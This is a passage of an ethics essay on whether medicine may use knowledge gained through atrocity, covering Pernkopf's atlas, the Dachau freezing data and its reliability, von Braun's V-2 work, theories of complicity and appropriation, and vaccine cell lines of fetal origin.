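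She could have closed the wound and left the patient in pain. She could have called a colleague, but other surgeons were already sending her the cases they couldn't solve, and nobody available had done this dissection. The standard atlases did not show the area in enough detail. She also owned Pernkopf's atlas, which she had received as a gift in 1982, a few years before she learned about its origin. Andrew Yee emailed her the relevant images, and she found the nerve. The patient recovered and was free of pain for the first time in years.

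If the AMA's rule applied to a surgeon's reference books, it would not have allowed this, since the woman wasn't dying. That seems a fault in the rule. Someone who would rather lose a leg than live with the pain has as strong a claim to help as many people whose lives are in danger do. Caplan includes disability and intense suffering, which deals with her case better.

### The Vienna Protocol

Mackinnon and Yee put the question to Joseph Polak, a rabbi in Boston who had survived the Westerbork and Bergen-Belsen camps as a child. His answer forms part of the Vienna Protocol, a ruling on human remains from the Holocaust that he first presented at a Yad Vashem symposium in May 2017. The published text is in Polak (2017), in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains*, and the argument about the atlas goes roughly like this:

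1. Jewish law forbids deriving benefit from the dead, and this would normally rule out the paintings.
2. Saving a life (*pikuach nefesh*) overrides almost every other commandment. The exceptions are the bans on murder, idolatry, and incest or adultery.
3. Most authorities would therefore permit the paintings where they help to save lives, as in surgery, and some would permit them for teaching medicine.
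4. Whoever uses them must make it known to everyone exactly what they are.

For the last step, Polak relies on a ruling by Isser Yehuda Untermann, a former chief rabbi of Israel. Asked about sacks of earth containing the remains of Jewish martyrs, Untermann ruled that they should be buried in a separate grave under a massive monument explaining what was there. Polak treats a full explanation as the atlas's equivalent of that monument, one that gives the dead "at least some of the dignity to which they are entitled."

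Polak and the ethicist Michael Grodin add, in their article with Yee, that using the atlas is probably mandatory if it would certainly save a life. Their argument also differs from the usual secular one about consent, because in Jewish law people do not own their bodies. Even a willing donor therefore could not have authorised the paintings in the ordinary way.

Polak seems to have applied the life-saving principle generously. The Jerusalem Post's *The Nazi anatomy book that raises the ultimate ethical question* repeats his comment to the BBC that the atlas was permissible if it would heal the patient and "give them their life back." That is kind and sensible, but giving a patient her life back is different from keeping her alive, and a principle that covers both could cover much of medicine.

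Another difficulty is that at most eight of the 1,377 executed people were Jewish. A rabbi can tell observant Jews what their law permits, but he can't give permission on behalf of an Austrian whom the Nazis beheaded for resistance. Yee and colleagues argue that the conditions make sense outside Judaism. They are right, but the conditions then need a justification that doesn't depend on Polak's authority. BU Today's *Should Doctors Learn from Nazi Medical Research on Holocaust Victims?* reports that Grodin's group tried and failed to identify the people in the paintings and notify their families. Grodin says that survivors and their families disagree about using the atlas but all think that users must know where it came from.

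Others have since used the protocol for the remains of different groups. Hildebrandt's *The history of the Vienna Protocol* (2025) relates it to the ethics of studying African American remains.

### Two surveys of surgeons

Mackinnon, Yee and others also surveyed surgeons for *Nerve Surgeons' Assessment of the Role of Eduard Pernkopf's Atlas* (Yee, Coombs and colleagues, 2019). They emailed members of the American Society for Peripheral Nerve and users of PASSIO Education, a website that teaches nerve surgery by video. A quarter of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the 182 responses came through the website.

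The questionnaire explained the atlas's history and asked whether respondents were comfortable using it. It then asked whether they would use it under four conditions: viewers are told the history before they see the pictures, bioethicists agree that the use benefits patients, a rabbinical court agrees that the life-saving principle applies, and there is an official memorial to the victims.

*Oral and maxillofacial surgeons' assessment of the role of Pernkopf's atlas* (2020) repeated the exercise with members of three American societies for surgeons of the mouth, jaw and face. These surgeons have their own reason to value the atlas's pictures of the head and neck.

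| | Nerve surgery | Oral and maxillofacial surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 182 | 181 |
| Knew of the atlas | 59% | 49% |
| Were using it | 13% | 9% |
| Comfortable using it, knowing its history | 69% | 42% |
| Undecided | 17% | 25% |
| Uncomfortable | 15% | 33% |
| Undecided or uncomfortable people who became comfortable under the conditions | 76% | 75% |

If these figures are right, the conditions raised the share who were comfortable to about 93 percent of the nerve group and 85 percent of the oral surgeons. In the nerve group, 93 percent of the undecided became comfortable, but only 59 percent of those who had been uncomfortable did. Of the 20 respondents of Jewish descent, eight were comfortable at first and 15 after reading the conditions, while five still refused.

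These results show that many surgeons who hesitate are not absolutely opposed. They are weak evidence that the conditions changed people's minds, because some people give way when asked twice, and the researchers had no comparison group that they asked again without conditions. Two of the conditions also assume that experts have approved the use, which is much of what a hesitant surgeon is unsure about, so agreement under those conditions is unsurprising.

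The samples have other limits. Most people in the nerve survey didn't reply, and those who did may have cared more about the atlas than those who didn't. Most of the answers came from a website that Mackinnon and Yee had founded. Everyone who answered was a surgeon or training to be one, so the surveys don't show what patients or victims' relatives would accept. Even if every surgeon approved of using the atlas, that wouldn't show that using it was right, since surgeons are among the people who gain from it.

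The nerve survey also tested whether the atlas was better. Respondents who were comfortable with it compared six of its plates with similar ones from Netter's, the atlas they used most, with the left and right positions randomised. Depending on the plate, 66 to 82 percent found Pernkopf's more useful for surgery. But people who refused to use the atlas took no part in the comparison, and 87 percent of all respondents were working without it.

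### A registry and a review board

Under all these rules, the person who wants the material decides whether to use it. Farahani and Janhonen instead propose an institute under UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, to keep a registry of unethical but scientifically valuable data. Anyone who wanted to use the data would apply through a local ethics committee to a board of ethicists, doctors, scientists and representatives of the victims.

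The board would require a minimum expected benefit, measured in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction. Anyone publishing work that used the data would label each reference to it as unethical research and leave out the original researchers' names. They would also be encouraged to pledge time or money to the institute.

A QALY threshold would treat Mackinnon's patient more fairly than a rule about saving lives. Suppose severe pain reduced the value of each year of her life to 0.5, surgery raised it to 0.8, and she lived another 30 years. The operation would be worth 0.3 × 30, or 9 QALYs. Saving the life of someone who then lived two years at 0.7 would be worth 1.4 QALYs.

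The threshold could still allow the data to be used in cosmetics, though, which Farahani and Janhonen want to prevent. A skin cream that gave each of a million users a thousandth of a QALY would produce 1,000 QALYs in total, far more than the knee operation. The board would need to set a minimum benefit per person, either alongside the minimum total or in place of it.

Leaving out the experimenters' names denies Rascher a citation he doesn't deserve, but it also makes it harder for readers to look up what he did. A reference that identifies him as a perpetrator would be better.

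### Whether the conditions do any work

A sceptic could say that setting conditions merely makes people feel better about using a technology they were going to use anyway. One way to check is to ask whether a condition could ever stop them from using it or change how they use it.

Requiring a minimum benefit can prevent some uses, such as the skin cream. A requirement to tell the patient can too. Berger's *Squaring an anatomy atlas' Nazi history with its potential to heal* describes a woman he calls Alice, an active member of a St. Louis synagogue, who had severe arm pain. Mackinnon offered to show her the injured nerve in the atlas but first explained whose bodies it showed. Alice paused and then agreed. If she had refused, Mackinnon would have had to explain the injury another way.

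The woman with the painful knee was already on the operating table when Mackinnon decided to send for the pictures, so it was a bad time to ask her about using them. A surgeon who might need the atlas should discuss it with the patient beforehand, along with the risks of the operation.

Paying respect to the victims does much less by itself. Yee and colleagues dedicate their article to the unknown person in Endtresser's painting, which is decent of them, but a dedication could accompany any use, even a frivolous one. It has some value when it helps readers remember, but it can't make an unjustified use acceptable.

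Disclosure also has to be accurate. Mackinnon calls the book the "atlas of the Holocaust" and tells patients that the bodies have no fat because the people were starved. She clearly means well, but about half the plates date from outside the Nazi years, and most of the victims the investigators traced were prisoners executed in Vienna, few of them Jewish. Describing a beheaded resistance fighter as a starved camp inmate does little to restore that person's dignity.

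People can satisfy the condition that no alternative exists indefinitely by never making one, even though it looks like the strictest condition. Yee told Berger that a new atlas would take more than two decades and millions of dollars, and that medical schools have better uses for the money. If anatomists had started one when the history came out in the 1980s, it might have been ready by about the time of the knee operation. Mackinnon had good reason to open the book during that operation, but her profession has a weaker excuse for still needing it. Anyone who relies on the lack of an alternative should be helping to produce one.

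### Who checks

An editor can refuse a paper that ignores the AMA's four duties, but nobody has similar control over the use of the atlas. *Body of evidence* reports that in 1997 the University of Vienna sent libraries a one-page letter about Pernkopf's Nazi connections and the possible victims, and left them to decide "whether and in what way" to use the book. One library moved its copies to its history of medicine collection. Grodin found his medical school's copy on the open shelves, with the SS signatures intact.

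Thousands more copies are in private hands, and the publisher's decision to stop printing and licensing the atlas has no effect on them. No one oversees a surgeon who consults one alone in an office.

The conditions also came largely from people who already favoured some use. Hildebrandt had recommended continued use of the atlas in *How the Pernkopf Controversy Facilitated a Historical and Ethical Analysis*, and later advised Mackinnon on how to use it ethically. Hildebrandt, Polak and Mackinnon co-wrote the article on the knee operation, which found that Mackinnon's decision met the conditions. Berger's account suggests that Mackinnon asked Polak before operating, while The Jerusalem Post says she asked him afterwards. None of this shows that they were wrong, and they have been unusually open about what they did, but an independent assessment would be more convincing.

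Farahani and Janhonen's board could not answer in the middle of an operation, so it would have to approve types of use in advance, such as rare nerve operations where the standard atlases have failed, and then check a sample of cases afterwards. Hospitals could do this now, without waiting for UNESCO, by asking surgeons to record when they open the atlas and why.

### From data to products

Conditions are easiest to apply when a few experts make separate decisions and can write down their reasons. Mackinnon and Yee's teaching videos, which drew heavily on the atlas, had already reached a much wider audience, with more than 4 million views. Most viewers had no way of knowing where the anatomy came from. In the nerve survey, 81 percent of the respondents who were already willing to use the atlas under the four conditions were comfortable with adding its images to the videos, provided there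 was no profit, no downloads, a preface on the history and a link to a memorial. These conditions for the videos bind whoever runs the website, so nobody has to check on each viewer.

The same shift would be necessary for a product that millions of people use. A manufacturer can find out once whether a clean alternative exists and can publish an honest history, but it can't easily sort its customers by need. The survival coat that Hayward designed with the Dachau data might save a trawlerman in the North Atlantic, but a weekend sailor who never leaves the harbour could buy the same coat. So whoever approves the product has to judge it by what most people will use it for.

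Disclosures also become less effective as they become more common. The AMA's council excused "generally accepted historical data" from the disclaimer, presumably because students would soon skip a warning about Vesalius if it appeared in every anatomy textbook. For a mass product, a full account that anyone can easily find is probably better than a sentence on every label. The label on a trawlerman's coat need not mention Dachau, but the maker should be able to tell him about it if he asks.

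## Was the wrong needed, and are its results reliable?

A trawlerman might also ask whether designing his survival coat required freezing prisoners, and whether the measurements were reliable. The answers matter to people who would use tainted results and to people who would refuse them.

If a discovery would have come anyway, its users owe the wrongdoer little credit. Suppose it benefits the public by *b* each year, and the wrong brought it forward by *t* years. The wrong then contributed *b* × *t*, because the public would have had the benefits of all the later years without it. Refusing to use the discovery does little harm only if a clean substitute exists now. Evidence that the wrong was unnecessary does not show that one exists, though it appeals to people who favour refusal because it suggests that little would be lost. A woman with a fistula still needs the operation Sims developed,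 even if another surgeon would have invented it without him.

Unreliable results would end the argument. Caplan points out that nobody would need to debate how to use the Dachau information if it were useless.

### The freezing experiments

German airmen who came down in the North Sea were dying of cold, some after rescuers had pulled them out alive. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, wanted to know how long a man could survive, what he should wear and how to warm him up. According to Pozos, in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, a chapter in a military textbook on medical ethics, the experiments at Dachau began on August 15, 1942. Sigmund Rascher worked at first with two better-trained scientists, Ernst Holzloehner and a colleague named Finke.

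They put prisoners, some naked and some in flying suits and life jackets, into a tank of water kept between about 2 and 12 °C with ice. They recorded the prisoners' core temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry as they lost consciousness, then tried to revive some of the prisoners with hot baths, blankets, massage, heated sleeping bags, heat lamps and drugs. Rascher also forced women prisoners to lie naked against the frozen men. In a report dated September 10, *Translation of Document 1618-PS* (1942), he judged this method too slow.

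Hot baths worked best. The doctors also noticed that a person's core temperature keeps falling for a while after rescue, an effect now called afterdrop, and thought this might explain the deaths on rescue boats.

Nobody knows how many people the experiments killed. An American investigator's report listed 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths, but Rascher's assistant Walter Neff spoke of 280 to 300 prisoners and 80 to 90 deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?* puts the deaths at 80 to 100, and Caplan puts the number of prisoners at 300 to 400. Part of the gap may be because Rascher continued alone until May after Holzloehner and Finke left in October 1942.

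### What researchers could learn without killing anyone

The main finding, that rapid rewarming works better, was not new. Georg Weltz, who ran an aviation medicine institute in Munich, had already chilled guinea pigs and found that rapid warming saved more of them. A Russian scientist had reported the same thing in 1894. Weltz said he sent his results to the German navy, and Pozos writes that rapid rewarming was the navy's treatment by 1942. The Dachau doctors reasonably objected that furry animals may not be a good guide to people, but Pozos thinks they could have learned most of what they reported by cooling Luftwaffe volunteers by 2 or 3 °C, with no risk of death.

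Volunteers can't replace the near-fatal measurements that John Hayward relied on, but they can still take a researcher surprisingly far. Junaid and Mahmud-Or-Rashid (2024), in *Computational insights into survival durations and prehospital interventions in accidental cold-water immersion*, set out an equation that Hayward and colleagues published in 1975. After the first 15 minutes in water at *T* °C, a person's core temperature falls each minute by

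0.0785 − 0.0034 × *T*

In water at 5 °C, the cooling rate is 0.0615 °C a minute. If the person starts at 37.2 °C and begins to die at 30 °C, the survival time is 15 + 7.2/0.0615, or about 132 minutes.

The figure of 30 °C is an assumption that volunteers can't test. The Dachau records don't provide a clearly better figure, because they disagree with one another. Pozos's summary puts death between 24.2 and 25.7 °C, while a table of seven deaths that he reprints from the original report lists temperatures as high as 29.2 °C. If cooling continues at the same rate, reaching the lowest of these temperatures would take 226 minutes and reaching the highest would take 145. A coastguard deciding when to call off a search would need to know which was right.

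Accidents provide some of the data that Hayward thought no one could obtain ethically. In 1999 doctors in Tromsø, Norway, revived Anna Bågenholm, a skier whose core temperature had dropped to 13.7 °C after she fell through ice. One survivor can't replace a set of cooling curves, but her case shows that people can survive below the temperatures at which Rascher's prisoners died.

### The Alexander report

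In June 1945, Leo Alexander, an American army doctor, was looking for evidence of medical crimes. German scientists told him about their animal experiments but denied knowing of any on people. He then gained access to Heinrich Himmler's captured papers. Alexander wrote that Rascher "wallowed in blood," but that Rascher's final report met all the criteria of objective observation. He recommended that American air-sea rescue services adopt hot-water rewarming immediately.

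He later decided that parts of the data were unreliable. Cohen explains that Rascher told Himmler the prisoners took 53 to 100 minutes to die, but his own laboratory notes showed that they took from 80 minutes to five or six hours.

The American government released Alexander's report in 1946, hoping that science and industry would benefit. That year the physiologist G. W. Molnar used the data in the Journal of the American Medical Association without raising any moral question. In 1955 doctors at a children's hospital in Washington cited the report at length in an article on cooling patients for heart surgery, and urged colleagues to look through more captured Nazi documents. The Los Angeles Times cites a count of at least 45 articles published since the war that drew on Nazi experiments. Cohen adds that such articles often don't tell readers how the experimenters got their data.

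Researchers still use Molnar's work. Junaid and Mahmud-Or-Rashid compare their computer model with his survival figures, among others, and describe his research only as experimental. Someone who relies on their model may therefore depend slightly on data from Dachau without knowing it.

### Why Pozos stopped wanting the data

In the late 1980s, when about 1,000 Americans a year were dying of exposure, a colleague sent Robert Pozos the Alexander report. Pozos had put hundreds of volunteers into icy water at his laboratory in Minnesota but never let their temperature fall by more than 2 °C. He saw that the report could provide data on larger drops, but the New England Journal of Medicine turned down his plan to publish the data with a commentary. "I want to know if the data is good, should we use it?" he asked. At the time, he wanted ethicists to give him a rule.

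He later concluded that much of the data is good but that scientists should not use it, because he thought doing so reinforces the Nazi idea that some people are worth less than others. He had felt the pull of wartime research himself during the 1991 Gulf War, when he tested protective suits on consenting American marines and was struck by his own urge to do as much as possible for the troops.

A doctor could reply that she uses a cooling curve to save a stranger because everyone's life matters. But Pozos's position is honest, because he gave up results that he believed in and that would have helped his own work.

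### Berger's review

Robert Berger's *Nazi Science* (1990) assessed the scientific quality of the experiments and found serious defects. Mydske and Thomassen quote his list of defects in *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients* (2020). Other accounts of the experiments help explain his criticisms.

Berger found that the experiments had no orderly protocol, used inadequate methods and were carried out erratically. Even Pozos, who defends the data, records that the doctors could not measure blood pressure because the prisoners were too rigid, and could not take electrocardiograms while the prisoners were in the water.

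Berger also found inconsistencies throughout the report, such as the conflicting times of death, as well as evidence of falsification and hints of fabrication. Rascher faked other things too, including a drug called Polygal.

Finally, Berger thought that many of the conclusions did not follow from the facts. One conclusion, that water temperature made no significant difference to cooling between 2 and 12 °C, looks doubtful. Hayward's equation gives a cooling rate of 0.072 °C a minute at 2 °C and 0.038 at 12 °C, so a person should cool almost twice as fast in the colder water.

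Berger told The New York Times that the data "cannot advance science or save human lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Dr. Robert Berger, who discredited Nazi medical experiments, dies at 86*.

Another common objection is that the prisoners were starving. Thin people cool faster, so the curves would probably make a healthy fisherman's chances look worse than they are. This mistake is fairly safe when designing a survival suit, which will end up warmer than it needs to be, but dangerous when running a search, because the boats might go home while people in the water were still alive.

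### Replies to Berger

Pozos replies that Rascher did not invent the project or work on it alone, and that the report to Himmler listed Holzloehner as its main author. He adds that judging work from 1942 by later standards is unfair, since researchers then often published studies of a few cases without statistics. Both points are fair, but neither explains why Rascher's notes contradict his report.

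Pozos also argues that Germany needed accurate answers because it was fighting for survival. The Luftwaffe did need them, but Rascher needed to please Himmler, and Cohen reports a theory that Rascher made his findings look better for that reason. F. Rein, a leading German physiologist who heard the results during the war, thought they contained nothing significantly new.

His best evidence is that later researchers confirmed some of the findings by ethical means. The mild part of the Dachau cooling curves fits records of American airmen rescued from cold water. In 1979 a team including Hayward found that moderate drinking did not change how fast volunteers cooled. The Dachau doctors had reported the same. In 1994 researchers found that warming chilled volunteers with another person's body did not work well, as Rascher had found, but they still called the Dachau results "invalid and unusable."

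These confirmations add less to the data's value than they seem to. Once studies with volunteers have confirmed a finding, scientists can cite those studies instead. The findings that cannot be confirmed this way concern people close to death, and the records are worst for those cases. Confirming the milder measurements does make the others somewhat more believable, but less so if the experimenters have already changed their account.

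Bad data can also do harm. Mydske and Thomassen looked for evidence that applying heat to hypothermic patients before they reach hospital is dangerous. They screened 2,302 articles, found eight that met their criteria, and judged the evidence too poor to show any such danger. Yet many papers warn against applying heat, most without a citation. Mydske and Thomassen suspect that some conclusions from Dachau survived Berger's criticism, including the idea that afterdrop may fatally disturb the heart's rhythm.

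The Dachau experiments are not solely to blame for the fear of rapid warming, because a surgeon in Napoleon's army had warned against it long before, and the Dachau doctors themselves favoured hot baths. But if rescuers leave people cold because of this fear, which nobody has properly tested, patients may die.

### Whether bad ethics makes bad science

Some opponents of using the Nazi data thought they could reject it without examining the details. Arnold Relman, who edited the New England Journal of Medicine, asked of such work, "how can anyone believe it? How can anyone want to believe it?" The philosopher Allen Buchanan sat on a committee that reviewed research on people. According to Cohen, he found that the ethically sound experiments were also scientifically sound, and concluded that the Nazi experiments must have been scientifically unsound. This doesn't follow, because unethical experiments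 could be scientifically sound too.

Cruel research is plausibly less reliable than other research. It often has to be secret, so other scientists can't check it. The University of Marburg turned Rascher down for a post because his thesis was classified and the professors couldn't read it. Coerced subjects may also be ill, which can distort the results, and a man willing to kill people for his career would probably falsify data too.

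But plenty of unethical research has met the scientific standards of its time. In 1966 Henry Beecher described 22 ethically dubious American studies conducted since the Second World War, and their results stayed in the literature. Other scholars have questioned the label "pseudo-science" for the Nazi experiments. In *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016) confirmed more than 15,700 victims and treated the experiments as part of mainstream German medicine. Prestigious institutions supported the experiments, and the quality of the work varied.

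It is therefore better to check each study. The Berlin anatomist Hermann Stieve used the organs of executed women to study how fear affects the menstrual cycle, and some people suspected him of inventing data. In *Anatomist Hermann Stieve used Nazi victims for his research*, Winkelmann and Freiberger (2022) collected 304 case descriptions from his publications and matched 88 of them to 33 identifiable women, so he can't have invented those women.

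Lynn Gillam warned that calling the data worthless can also be a way to avoid the moral question. In 1988 Caplan suspected that scientists who flatly denounced the data wanted to distance themselves from the Nazis. This doesn't show that they were wrong about its quality, and Berger's criticisms stand whatever anyone's motives were. A good test is to ask opponents whether a reliable set of Rascher's notes should be used if someone found one. Those who would still refuse to use the notes have a moral objection and should defend it as a moral objection.

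### The V-2 and the Moon

Rockets differ from the other cases because nobody doubts that they work. Germany fired the V-2, a long-range missile, at London and Antwerp late in the war. Wernher von Braun directed its development at Peenemünde. After British bombers attacked Peenemünde in August 1943, the Germans moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, where prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp dug, slept and built the rockets. About 60,000 people passed through the camp and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. The historian Michael Neufeld links roughly half of those deaths to the V-2, so producing the rocket probably killed more people than its attacks, which killed about 5,000.

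Von Braun knew about the prisoners. He visited the tunnels repeatedly, and in August 1944 he wrote to Albin Sawatzki, a production manager, that he had gone to the Buchenwald camp to look for prisoners with technical skills and had arranged their transfer with the commandant. After the war he admitted that conditions in the tunnels were terrible but said he could have done nothing about them. His defenders note that the Gestapo briefly arrested him in March 1944. Protesting would certainly have been dangerous, but that hardly explains why he went to Buchenwald to find prisoners.

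The American army brought von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues to the United States under Operation Paperclip, which recruited German scientists despite their pasts. It also shipped home parts for about 100 V-2s and fired dozens of the rockets in New Mexico. Von Braun's team then developed the Redstone missile from the V-2. A modified Redstone launched the first American satellite in 1958, and another carried Alan Shepard into space in 1961. Von Braun later led the NASA centre that developed the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Arthur Rudolph, who had run V-2 production in the tunnels, managed the Saturn V programme.

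The forced labour added little to what these engineers knew. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, before the tunnels had produced any rockets. Prisoners there built copies of a working design, though the engineers learned something when early production models broke up in flight. With the drawings and the designers, the Americans could have built their own V-2s, at greater cost and probably with some delay.

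It is harder to say whether the Moon landing needed von Braun. The United States had other rocket builders. Karel Bossart's team at the company Convair developed the Atlas, which put John Glenn into orbit in 1962. Another company, Rocketdyne, made the Saturn V's main engines, which it had begun developing for the air force. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer in Virginia, campaigned to send a small landing craft down from lunar orbit, a plan von Braun's centre at first opposed.

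On the other hand, the Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four flights even though the Soviet Union had excellent engineers. The Saturn V never lost a crew. That suggests von Braun's team was unusually good, although the Soviet engineers had less money and skipped important ground tests.

Someone would probably have reached the Moon without von Braun, but perhaps not by 1969. The V-2 was harder to do without, since Rocketdyne's engineers began by studying its engine and the Soviet programme began by copying the whole rocket. But the American physicist Robert Goddard had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, so large ones would very likely have followed eventually.

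### Discoveries made more than once

General evidence also suggests that inventions seldom depend on one person. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a society has the necessary knowledge and tools, somebody is almost bound to take the next step. Robert Merton, who studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber, went further in 1961. He thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because rivals stopped work when they heard that someone else had succeeded.

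Sims's operation partly fits this pattern. In 1840, several years before Sims began, the Virginia surgeon John Peter Mettauer reported closing a fistula with lead wire.

The lists are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. The expected number of apples that exactly *k* men reach for is about 1,000/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718. The result is close to Merton's figures:

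| People who made the discovery | Merton's cases | Random picking |
|---|---|---|
| None | not counted | 368 |
| One | not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five or more | 17 | 4 |

In Price's model, 632 apples get picked, and 368 of those, or 58 percent, have only one picker. So Merton could have found all his multiple discoveries in a world where most discoveries had a single author. The single-author discoveries could still have been made later by someone else, since an apple nobody picks this year is still there next year. But a delay can be serious when people are dying of the disease the discovery would cure.

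The lists also depend on how loosely one defines "the same" discovery, and some of the discoverers may have heard about each other's work. More importantly here, the lists mostly record discoveries that many people were free to pursue. No decent scientist would have repeated Rascher's lethal experiments, so the usual competition between laboratories gives no reason to expect an ethical version of them. A second discoverer is also not always more innocent than the first. Mettauer operated on enslaved women too, and while Rascher was freezing prisoners at Dachau, Japanese scientists were studying frostbite by experimenting on people.

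## Does the user take part in the wrong?

When John Hayward used the Dachau cooling curves in Canada, Sigmund Rascher had been dead for more than thirty years, so nothing Hayward did could have helped him freeze anyone. This is a problem for the charge of complicity, since complicity usually means helping.

### Sharing in an act that is over

In *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) hold that an accomplice must do something that contributes, or at least could contribute, to the wrong. Someone who merely pardons a crime that is completely over may therefore not be complicit in it.

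Another account of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, turns their view into a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is how responsible the person is, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what was happening. *B* is how bad the wrong was, *C* is how much the person contributed to it, and *S* is how much the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes a lot but deserves no blame, because *R* is zero.

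Hayward acted freely and knew what Rascher had done, so his *R* is high. But his *C* is zero, which makes the first part of the formula zero even though *B* is enormous. *S* is less obvious, because both men wanted to know how long someone can survive in cold water. Rascher's wrong, however, was killing prisoners to find out, and Hayward did not want that. Someone who admired Rascher's murders would be seriously at fault and deserve some blame because of *S*, but Lepora and Goodin wouldn't call him complicit unless he had also contributed.

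Christopher Kutz has a broader view, that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, calls this the Complicity Principle. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, people commonly assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. Under that assumption, the members of a large enough group could all escape accountability, because each may be able to say truthfully that the harm would have happened anyway. Kutz's best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which no single airman could have prevented by staying at home.

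This covers the airmen but not Hayward, who never joined Rascher's project. Working on the same problem did not make him a participant, any more than it did the Norwegian doctors who revived Anna Bågenholm.

Anyone who accuses a later user of complicity therefore has to find some other link, such as endorsement. Farahani and Janhonen borrow two ideas from Thomas Aquinas, complicity by flattery and by not denouncing, and think that using the Nazi data endorses the methods, even if the user doesn't mean to. But flattery helps a wrongdoer only if he is alive to hear it, so endorsing his crimes after he is dead and they have stopped may be vile, but it is not taking part in them.

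A better argument for complicity is that the wrongdoer expected to have users. A thief may steal a bicycle because he knows a dealer who will buy it without asking where it came from. The dealer pays after the theft, but his known willingness to pay helped cause it. Rascher expected the Luftwaffe to use his results and a university to reward him for them, so both could be complicit in this way. He didn't expect a Canadian to use them to design suits for fishermen, so this argument doesn't implicate that designer.

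Finally, the user may be supporting the same kind of wrong where it is still going on. Lepora and Goodin treat condoning a wrong as complicity when it encourages further harm. Colb refuses to buy soap from companies that test on animals because buying it would support more testing. Whether accepting old results encourages new wrongdoers is partly an empirical question about deterrence.

### The Catholic distinctions

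Catholic theologians have a more detailed system, because priests hearing confession had to decide how far people were to blame for helping with other people's sins. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Vatican on bioethics, sets out the main distinctions in *Moral Reflections on Vaccines Prepared from Cells Derived from Aborted Human Fetuses* (2006). A bank robbery shows how the distinctions work.

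Someone who helps robbers because he wants the robbery to succeed cooperates formally, which is always wrong. If he helps without sharing their intention, he cooperates materially, which may or may not be wrong.

Material cooperation is immediate if the helper joins in the act itself, like a locksmith who opens the safe because the robbers have threatened him. It is mediate if he only supplies something that makes the act possible, like a shopkeeper who sells them a drill. Mediate cooperation is close if the shopkeeper sells them the drill outside the bank, and remote if he sold it years earlier to someone who passed it on. The more remote the cooperation is, the easier it is to justify.

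These are all examples of active cooperation. Cooperation is passive when someone fails in a duty to denounce or prevent a wrong, as when a guard sees the robbers and says nothing.

Mediate material cooperation can be acceptable for a serious enough reason. The Academy never accepts immediate material cooperation in a grave attack on human life. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant who only wanted to keep his job could hold the ladder for a master climbing into a house to commit rape.

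Farahani and Janhonen apply this system to the Nazi data. They think a scientist who knowingly chose the data would probably be guilty of active material cooperation, while a patient who later benefited would not. This distinction is sensible, since only the scientist chose the source. But the scientist can't help Rascher carry out experiments that are already over, and calling the scientist a cooperator suggests otherwise.

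### Appropriation of evil

Kaveny (2000), a legal scholar and theologian, argues in *Appropriation of Evil* that appropriation needs a category separate from cooperation. A cooperator has to decide whether to do something that will help another person do wrong, while an appropriator has to decide whether to use what another person's wrong has produced. Kaveny thinks Catholic moralists overlooked appropriation because they focused on the outward effects of actions, and appropriation mainly affects the appropriator's character.

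The worst form is ratification, in which the user adopts the wrong as if it were his own. Kaveny thinks this is always wrong, and an example would be a neo-Nazi who continued Rascher's research in the same spirit. People who condemn the act can still come to see it as the wrongdoer saw it, or deceive themselves about their own motives. Kaveny imagines an undertaker who opens an office near Al Capone's headquarters. He predicts the murders but doesn't intend them, since he has no influence over them. But his income depends on them, and he might find it hard to be glad if they stopped.

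This danger is real, and it may explain why the Washington doctors who cited the Dachau report wanted more documents like it. But the danger depends on how much someone relies on the source, and it hardly applies to a woman who has one fistula operation and never thinks about Sims again.

Kaveny finds the use of Nazi data extremely difficult to justify. The data was the purpose of the experiments, nobody could have obtained it decently, and today's researchers want it for much the same immediate reason as the experimenters did. Tissue from aborted fetuses differs on all three points. It is a by-product that the woman and her doctor weren't trying to obtain, some tissue could come from miscarriages, and the researchers' aims have nothing to do with the abortion. But abortions continue, so a laboratory can come to depend on a steady supply of tissue from them.

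The terms of supply also matter. Researchers who accept tissue that a clinic would otherwise throw away merely predict that there will be abortions. But if their contract requires the clinic to deliver a set number of fetal remains every year, Kaveny thinks they may intend the abortions, which would make them cooperators.

Kaveny deliberately leaves out how much good using the Nazi data would do, so her view of it is not a final verdict on Hayward. Her category still describes his position better than complicity does, because he had to decide whether to use the results of something terrible that he could no longer help or hinder.

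### What the cell lines are

Vaccines are the best-documented test of these ideas. Viruses multiply only inside living cells, so companies need cells to grow the weakened viruses used in some vaccines. Several companies use cell lines, which are cells that laboratories have grown from a single sample, and some of those samples came from aborted fetuses.

| Cell line | Origin | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
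| WI-38 | Lung of a female fetus, early 1960s | Rubella, chickenpox |
| MRC-5 | Lung of a male fetus, 1966 | Hepatitis A, chickenpox, some rabies and polio vaccines |
| HEK293 | Fetal kidney, probably 1972 | Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine; tests of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine |

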